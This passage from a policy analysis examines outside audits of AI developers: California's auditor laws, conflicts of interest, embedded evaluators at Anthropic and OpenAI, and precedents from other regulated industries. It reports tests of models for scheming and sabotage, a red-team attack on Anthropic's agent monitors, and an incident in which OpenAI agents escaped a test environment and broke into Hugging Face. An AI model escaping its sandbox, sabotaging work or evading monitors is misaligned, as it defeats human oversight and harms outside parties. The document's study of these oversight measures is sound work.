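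Repeating a full audit costs about as much as the original, and developers would have to open their files to another set of outsiders. The supervisor would also have to recruit from the same few hundred people as the auditors and developers. To limit the industry's influence, Brundage and colleagues want many of the board's members to come from outside both AI and auditing. They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members, so that no single government controls the board. Such a board would be harder to capture, but probably slower to set up.

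Liability gives an auditor a financial reason to be careful, because people harmed by a negligent audit can sue. But most AI evaluators are small, and a single large judgment could presumably close one. METR, for example, had between 21 and 50 staff when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field. The developer might also sue if a critical report hurt its share price. Auditors could respond to the risk of lawsuits by refusing to examine the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour a "safe harbor", a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice. If this protection were too broad, neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable for harm that a competent audit would have prevented.

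### California's two laws

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. Each auditor must provide information about itself, pay an annual fee and sign a statement that every audit followed the law. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer the case to the Attorney General.

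The law bars auditors from conducting an audit if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Auditors also may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit. Earlier versions of the bill would have made them wait another 12 months, and would have barred them from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Dropping these fixed periods weakened the bill considerably. The general rule on independence may still cover an auditor who joins the company a week after passing it, but someone would have to argue that it applies.

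Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. The exemption avoids duplicate regulation, but an accountancy licence doesn't show that its holder understands AI.

The agency estimated that the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under the 2025 version of the bill, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover all of that, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a small nonprofit would struggle to pay.

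The companion law, SB 813, creates a more select group called independent verification organisations. GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which the governor approved on 9 September. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The Government Operations Agency is to ensure that these organisations have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. It will also convene working groups to identify safety standards. A mid-2026 version of the bill, summarised in California Assembly's *SB 813*, defined a verification organisation as an AI auditor that the agency had designated for its demonstrated expertise, whereas the registry lists those who may do audits.

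Both laws appear to let the company choose its auditor. The registry opens a year after the first Illinois audits could begin. Virginia may follow, since a 2026 law there required a state commission to recommend how to license such organisations, according to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified at hearings on the California bills.

### The argument over licensed private auditors

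The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, as the source of the bill. Fathom wants the government to set required safety outcomes and license private organisations to verify that developers achieve them. Developers would choose whether to join, and those that earned a certificate would gain partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic made a similar proposal in 2023, which would also let the private organisations penalise developers.

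Supporters expect verifiers to compete by inventing better tests, and to update those tests faster than a legislature could. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also argues that the arrangement would separate technical facts from political decisions about how much risk to accept. Brundage and many co-authors, including someone from Fathom, similarly doubt that governments alone have enough expertise and staff.

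In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Scholl argues from the history of credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate how safe each bundle was. If one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The government certified these agencies too, but a strict agency lost business at once, while penalties for leniency came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to do the minimum the government requires and to compete on speed and price. Their customers may not object, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

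The threat of losing a licence is especially weak when failures are rare. If a lenient verifier's certificates allowed a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, it would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99¹⁰). Revoking its licence after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent the harm, so the government would have to judge verifiers by the quality of their work.

Random assignment would stop companies from shopping around, but Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. Rewarding accuracy could preserve some of that competition. In Gujarat, auditors couldn't compete for clients under the new system, but in the second year they earned more for accuracy. A regulator could similarly send more work to verifiers whose findings hold up when rechecked. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge them, and the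 lack of such expertise was a main reason for using private verifiers. But government would need far fewer experts to check a sample of audits than to do them all. Private verifiers therefore seem workable if someone other than the developer assigns them, though Scholl's objection is hard to answer if developers can choose.

### Auditors with something to gain

An auditor who takes no fee can still depend on a developer. METR, a nonprofit funded mainly by donations, took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs developers to give it access.

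People who propose rules for auditors often have a stake in them. Desai, whose firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, recommends minimum qualifications, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention, and two of them work at the AI Underwriting Company. Both works disclose these affiliations, which don't make either proposal wrong. But readers should look for support from people who would gain nothing, such as the evidence from Gujarat.

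Desai also argues that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews. Similarly, SaferAI had helped write G42's safety framework before scoring it. G42 came third of the twelve companies, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The framework may have scored well because SaferAI gave good advice, but SaferAI was also likely to approve of a document that reflected its own ideas about risk management. SaferAI published its reasoning, so outsiders can check the scores for bias, but a second organisation scoring G42 against the same 65 criteria would have been a stronger safeguard.

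## What outside reviews of AI developers have covered so far

Outside reviewers have tested AI models before release, criticised developers' risk reports, attacked an internal monitoring system and investigated a serious incident. They have found weaknesses, but none of the reviews described below worked through a developer's safety framework clause by clause.

Two developers have promised reviews that are closer to a clause-by-clause audit. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised a review of procedural compliance about once a year, and G42 promised an annual external audit. These promises are not evidence that either review took place. Certification firms check numbered clauses, and Anthropic holds a certificate for ISO 27001, but that standard covers information security in any kind of organisation. A company could earn the certificate without testing whether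 its models could help with biological weapons.

An outside auditor may also have little internal audit work to build on. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve published frameworks a score of zero for internal audit, although some of those companies may have internal auditors whom their frameworks don't mention.

### Tests before release

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It describes this work as open-ended because the outside teams use their own methods to reach a conclusion about a particular ability. For GPT-5, they examined long-range autonomy, deception, and the planning of laboratory work and cyberattacks, among other things. In July 2026, Apollo Research compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (secretly pursuing aims the developer did not intend), as described in its *Scheming research*.

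The outside tests don't show whether OpenAI ran every test that its Preparedness Framework requires. OpenAI says they supplement the tests it runs under the framework.

An auditor could still learn a lot from the conditions of such a test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before its release. It got four and had to reduce the scope of its work, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Under the testing-time criterion derived earlier from the European code, four days would fail unless OpenAI had recorded why less time was enough.

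SecureBio's experience seems to be common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Developers can set such terms because evaluators have little to bargain with.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks from its own models. For the pilot report in 2025, METR received some unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk that a model could sabotage the company by secretly undermining its work or safeguards. In March 2026, METR published a review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated research and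 development, where the danger is that AI will speed up AI research too much for people to manage.

In these reviews, Anthropic presents its evidence and argument, and METR looks for flaws. METR distinguishes this from a full assessment, in which it would build its own case for how risky a model is. A reviewer who starts from the company's argument can spot a weak step but may miss something the company left out. Suppose the company argues that its monitoring system would catch a model trying to sabotage research. The reviewer could show that the system misses certain kinds of sabotage, but might never learn that one team had switched it off for a month.

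METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of models' research ability, monitoring for signs that research was accelerating, and a survey of how staff used the models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out of the public report.

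METR's reviews are closer to adequacy reviews than to compliance reviews, because METR mainly assesses whether the evidence supports Anthropic's conclusions about risk. That is harder to judge than whether a required meeting took place, and arguably more important. But a company could publish an excellent risk report and still break many of its procedural commitments.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, from early 2026, covered several developers at once. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each participant. The participants then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report, so its readers can't tell what was held back. METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies and to run periodically, so a developer can't avoid assessment by delaying a release.

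### Attacking the monitors

In March 2026 METR reported a more direct check on safeguards. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents (AI systems that can carry out tasks on their own for an extended period). METR says the staff member found several new vulnerabilities.

This is the kind of technical evidence that a compliance review needs, because it shows how a safeguard performs under attack. Whether the vulnerabilities count as nonconformities depends on what Anthropic promised. A monitoring system that a skilled attacker can evade could have met a promise only to monitor its agents, but the same vulnerabilities could have shown a breach if Anthropic had promised to catch nearly all attempts at sabotage. METR has run a similar exercise at OpenAI, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted by Mowshowitz.

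### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher examine its internal records of the incident. The three investigators first had two days on site and returned twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the investigators themselves described the limits of their work.

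The three investigators had six days, or at most 18 working days between them, and far more material than they could read. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The findings still have value because the investigators could check the most important passages themselves, but relying on the agents made them more likely to miss something.

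The investigators had no written standard to apply. They wanted to know what the agents had done and why. An auditor would have started with OpenAI's promises, and might have asked whether OpenAI's monitoring covered this exercise, as its framework required, and how soon the company reported the incident to the authorities. The same records could help answer both sets of questions.

The investigators helped to reveal the incident's scale. It led OpenAI to begin reviewing its agents' other activities and notifying organisations the agents had affected. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state still has to prove its case, but if the number is right, the outside investigators examined a small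 part of the problem, and a regulator would need a much broader review to find out whether OpenAI had fixed it.

### Three researchers lose their jobs

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. At least two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

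Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He suspected the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

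Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that the dismissals signalled to the remaining staff that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups.

OpenAI gave a different account, saying an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It said that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had written to its leadership, which urged the company to keep working with outside researchers.

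Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the three allegedly mishandled. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can have a reasonable confidentiality rule but enforce it more strictly against people who help its critics. Whoever is right, a written list of what employees may share, agreed with the evaluators before work starts, would protect the next person in Korbak's position better than a general assurance that OpenAI welcomes outside scrutiny.

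### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with a right to publish and access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same.

Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic said that embedded evaluators could "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". That would amount to a compliance review. But Anthropic also said that the details of embedded evaluation were still being worked out, and an auditor needs a list of the commitments before it can check much.

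According to NPR, Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. On the day of the announcement, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. One of their minimum conditions, listed in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, was that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers. Accenture seems to fail this condition. It is large enough to easily survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but a damning report on Anthropic's safety would make Anthropic's tools harder to promote.

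METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, looks much stronger. The six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. It withholds the architecture partly because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it when there is a real need.

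Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. When Amodei first proposed letting companies redact reports, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that a company with that right had "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too harsh for METR's terms, because using a redaction to hide an embarrassing finding would hurt Anthropic's reputation. Readers would still have to decide whom to believe, since they couldn't see the disputed passage.

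Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

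### OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the terms of two of these agreements with two of Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk teams | No approval needed; narrow redactions that METR can challenge in public |
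| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review one chapter of a risk report | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Code, training data, logs and intermediate versions, for agreed models, periods and questions | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
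| Transluce at OpenAI | Assess OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | Own conclusions, with redactions; nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI links the programme to the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz suspects OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them.

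The restrictions on talking to staff are the most worrying. Apollo can speak to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

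Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Under these terms, the auditor in the invented audit of quarterly threat-model reviews couldn't publish a manager's admission that the team had skipped one on the manager's word alone. If OpenAI declined to confirm such an admission, the auditor could say so and explain how this limited the conclusions, but the reader might never learn what the manager had said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also makes interviews much less useful for exposing conduct that left no record, which is where auditors need them most.

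Transluce's terms have some strengths. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap, because the public can't test those models and depends on what reviewers with access can report. METR's Frontier Risk Report drew partly on such models, and Apollo's pilot also covers some. OpenAI also has to approve the Transluce employees who take part, though it says it screens for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

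METR will start its work at OpenAI with the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has acknowledged that this review is less extensive than the assessment METR proposed in October. The scope of a further review, covering OpenAI's monitoring, was still under discussion in mid-November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

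Goodfire's specialists will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but an auditor should count its work as technical support for OpenAI rather than as a check on the company.

Apollo's pilot is the closest in form to an audit, because Apollo will test four written claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An evaluator can check the third claim against logs, much as an auditor checks a clause. But all four claims concern the behaviour of models, so OpenAI could pass every test while breaking its promises about who approves a release.

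Results from the current pilots will take time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's six-week pilot does not start until early December. Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

### Which clauses outsiders have checked

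Reviewers have concentrated on technical safeguards, although many governance clauses are easier to check. An auditor needs a virologist's help to judge a test for biological weapons, but can use a few dated documents to check whether a company published a change to its framework within 30 days. One likely reason for the focus on safeguards is that most of the evaluators developers invite specialise in AI models. Developers also decide what these evaluators examine, and may prefer questions about their models, even difficult ones, to simple questions about their managers.

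Publishing the terms of an evaluator's access at least makes it easier to see what the evaluator could not check. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually gave outsiders non-public access under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public. The table below covers only the reviews in this section and the tests of GPT-5.3-Codex described earlier.

| Kind of clause | Outside check | What the check settles, or what evidence could |
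|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Yes, for example by SecureBio at OpenAI | What the model can do, but not whether the developer ran every test it promised |
| Block dangerous requests | Yes, by the UK AI Security Institute on GPT-5.3-Codex | How well the filter withstands a skilled team |
| Monitor AI agents inside the company | Partly, by METR at Anthropic | Some weaknesses in the systems, but not how staff handle alerts |
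| Assess and report risks | Partly, by METR at Anthropic | Whether the evidence that Anthropic supplied supports its argument |
| Protect information | Partly, through Anthropic's ISO 27001 certificate | General security management, but not every promise about protecting model weights |
| Respond to incidents | Partly, by METR and Redwood at OpenAI | What happened in one case, but not whether OpenAI followed its procedures |
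| Use test results in release decisions | Planned for 2027, by Transluce at OpenAI | Decision records and interviews could settle it |
| Pause training or delay a release at a set threshold | None | Training logs and dated approvals could settle it |
| Give named managers real power over safety | None | Minutes and private interviews could settle it |
| Protect employees who raise concerns | None | Complaint records and private interviews could settle it |
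| Report incidents and publish framework changes on time | None | Dated reports and published versions could settle it |

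## Audits in other regulated industries and what they have achieved

AI developers in the United States still largely choose which of their promises an outsider may check. Listed companies, aircraft makers and medical device manufacturers have much less choice, because they generally can't sell their shares or products without an audit or a certificate. The European Union has also required yearly audits of the largest online platforms since 2023. These audits are the closest precedent for auditing AI developers, since they judge technology companies one legal obligation at a time.

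### Six kinds of audit side by side

| Audit of | Who writes the standard | Who audits | Access | Grades | What the public sees | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts (US) | Accounting and auditing boards under government oversight | An accounting firm that the company hires | Books, records and staff | Unqualified, qualified or adverse opinion, or no opinion | The opinions, with the accounts | Corrected accounts, lawsuits, possible delisting |
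| Airline operations | IATA, the airlines' trade association | Firms that IATA approves | What the airline agrees to as a condition of IATA membership | "Finding" against a requirement, "observation" against a recommendation | A register of airlines that passed | Correction, or removal from the register |
| Aircraft design (US) | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The FAA, and the manufacturer's own staff acting for it | Whatever the FAA needs | Approval or refusal | The certificate | No certificate, or grounded aircraft |
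| Nuclear plants | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | Visiting teams of experts from other plants and countries | By invitation; national regulators can insist | The IAEA issues recommendations, suggestions and good practices | Usually the IAEA's reports, but not WANO's | A follow-up visit; a national regulator can shut the plant |
| Medical devices | Legislators and ISO | Private firms that governments approve | Premises and records, including on surprise visits | 1 to 5 in the Single Audit Program | Mostly certificates | Correction, or loss of the certificate |
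| Large online platforms (EU) | EU legislators | A firm that the platform hires | All relevant data | Positive, positive with comments, negative | The report, with redactions, and the company's reply | Recommendations; only the European Commission can fine |

An auditor of a large American company gives two opinions, one on the accounts and one on the internal controls meant to keep them accurate. A single serious weakness makes the second opinion adverse even if every number in the accounts is right. An auditor of an AI company could make the same distinction when a model turned out to be safe but nobody with the proper authority had approved its release.

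The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded after the Chernobyl disaster, sends experienced staff from other plants to review a plant and keeps their report confidential. AI companies might find this kind of review attractive, and engineers may speak more freely to colleagues who won't publish what they hear. But a national regulator also inspects the same plant and can close it. An American AI developer that copied only the confidential review would not face inspections by a regulator with that power.

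The Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share one audit, grades nonconformities in an unusually mechanical way. A failure that affects safety only indirectly, such as a gap in training records, starts at grade 1, or grade 2 if an earlier audit also found it. A failure in design or production starts at grade 3, or grade 4 if it is a repeat. The auditor adds a point if the company had no documented procedure and another if it shipped a faulty device, up to a maximum of 5. The auditor must alert the regulators within five working days if there is one grade 5 or more than two grade 4s.

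Under the grading scheme, two auditors who agree on the facts will usually agree on the grade. Auditors of AI developers could adopt the scheme almost unchanged. A skipped safety test would start at grade 3 and rise to 4 if the developer released the model anyway. However, the grade does not depend on how much harm a failure could do, so a skipped test for biological weapons would get the same grade as a skipped test for spam.

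### Wirecard, the 737 MAX and PIP implants

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. An auditor normally asks a bank directly how much money a client holds there. The Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly looked after the money. The standard was clear and the auditor was qualified, but EY accepted evidence supplied by people who could have faked it.

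Information also failed to reach the right people before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees certify parts of the design on its behalf. New flight-control software on the MAX could push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. In a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements about when this software could act. Outside experts can't judge a hazard that the company understates, so the group left the software out of its report, and pilots' manuals didn't mention it.

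The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, audited PIP's quality system but announced its visits in advance, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certification firm had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless it had evidence of a problem. PIP's purchase records would have shown that it was buying too little of the approved gel. European law now requires surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years.

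In each case, the company controlled the evidence that mattered most. An AI auditor faces the same risk when a developer exports its own logs or chooses which version of a model to submit for testing. Taking the logs directly from the system that produces them would be like a financial auditor writing to the bank to confirm a company's balance.

### How an audit under the Digital Services Act works

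The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must deal properly with reports of illegal content, explain how they recommend posts, and assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to children or to elections. Article 37 requires each company to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it meets these duties. Zornetta (2026) counts the audits among the Act's most significant innovations, because critics had long described platforms' transparency reports as public relations that nobody could verify.

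The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) contains the detailed rules. For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- **Positive.** The company complied.
- **Positive with comments.** The company complied, but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks that the company uses to measure itself, or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion.
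- **Negative.** The company did not comply.

The auditor needs a "high but not absolute" level of confidence to give any of the three opinions. If the overall opinion isn't positive, the report must recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to the text of the Digital Services Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The company then publishes a reply saying what it will do.

In a Digital Services Act audit, a negative conclusion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so every obligation is in effect a compulsory clause. Google (2024) listed 65 obligations that applied to YouTube in its first audit. A company with an independent 6% chance of failing each obligation would pass all 65 about 2% of the time (0.94⁶⁵). In the first round of audits, which the companies published in late 2024, 18 of 19 services received a negative overall opinion, according to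 Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* names Wikipedia as the exception. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the share at 84%, or 16 services, probably because it counts two refusals to give an opinion separately.

Nearly every company fails on the overall opinion, so readers can't use it to judge which companies are more careful. It also doesn't show how badly a company failed. The key to YouTube's results describes one kind of negative conclusion as "partial compliance". The conclusions on single obligations are much more informative, and they are also where the auditors differ.

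### Whose definition the auditors used

The Digital Services Act (DSA) uses many words, such as "timely" and "frequently", that somebody has to define before an auditor can check compliance. Holznagel read most of the first audit reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found that the auditors had largely let the platforms define them. EY's report on Facebook repeats the text of the law as its criterion and adds the company's own definition where there is one. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, states that EY will not give opinions on legal interpretation.

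The Act requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" way, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours. It also requires them to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. An auditor who accepts Facebook's threshold can only check whether Facebook follows its own rule. Auditing an AI developer against a safety framework it wrote has the same weakness. Here, however, a legislature wrote the standard, and the company regained control of it by defining its terms.

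The Commission's rules are partly to blame, because they require auditors to define their criteria "on the basis of" information that includes the company's benchmarks. Holznagel argues that this requirement can cover only the choice of measurements, because the Act requires auditors to assess whether a company complies with the law, not with its own interpretation of it. He accepts that auditors who interpret the law themselves will sometimes disagree, which he considers an advantage. That seems right for the first few years, because nobody notices a definition that every auditor copies from its client. If one auditor publishes a limit of 24 hours and another publishes a limit of 72, the Commission can see the dispute and settle it.

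FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, ran readability tests on X's terms of service to decide whether they were in "clear, plain, intelligible" language, and published the benchmark.

Auditors were even more cautious about algorithms. EY, KPMG and Deloitte each stated that they gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithmic systems. EY explained that algorithms may contain biases and may not work as intended, which, as Holznagel points out, is a reason to examine them. EY did inspect YouTube's code and documents to confirm that the published description of its recommendations was accurate, but a description can be accurate even if the system it describes is harmful.

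### Procedure and substance

Article 34 of the Act requires a platform to assess the systemic risks that its service creates, and Article 35 requires it to reduce them. Under the Commission's rules, auditors must judge whether the company's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". On paper, then, the audit checks whether the measures are adequate as well as whether the company has complied.

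Most auditors in the first round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) checked only procedure. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, examined all 19 reports and found that auditors mainly asked whether the company had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. The Act also requires a new assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do this. None of the three said whether a particular launch should have triggered an assessment, because that would have required deciding how much impact is critical.

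The auditors had an excuse, since no benchmark existed and they would have had to invent any threshold. The results still show that when a law requires an adequacy review and nobody supplies a measure, auditors go back to the compliance questions they know how to answer, and readers may think the auditors have judged the risk itself.

### X changes its auditor

X provides the clearest comparison between two auditors, because different firms audited it in successive years. Although the Commission had opened an investigation into X in December 2023, FTI reached conclusions on the obligations under investigation, and two of them, on Articles 34 and 35, were negative. It found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations and advertising affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but never produced the assessment.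 X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. FTI objected that X presented this policy purely as a safeguard, although it can also create risk.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission's investigation was still under way and might contradict them. X then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the matters the Commission was investigating.

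BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. In the first round, auditors gave no conclusions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok for the same reason. Albert suspects that the auditors also fear lawsuits if the Commission later contradicts them.

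The Act allows for auditors who can't reach a conclusion, as long as they explain why. But the group's argument would apply to every audit, because a regulator might always know something that the auditor doesn't. The auditor only has to reach reasonable confidence from the evidence it can get, and EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel sees no legal basis for skipping obligations that a regulator already has reason to suspect were breached, and FTI showed that an auditor could judge them.

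The change of auditor doesn't prove that X was looking for leniency, and some other audit laws require companies to change auditors regularly. BDO didn't declare X compliant on the disputed points, but it published no criticism on them either, and X broke no rule by making the change. An AI law could prevent this by requiring a company to get a regulator's consent before leaving an auditor after a negative finding, and by requiring the new auditor to report on each of the old one's open findings.

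### The second round

KPMG compared the second-round audit reports on 23 services, most of them published in late 2025. It found that the share of positive conclusions on individual obligations had risen from 72% to 79%, while the share of negative ones had fallen from 11% to 6%. KPMG audits some platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

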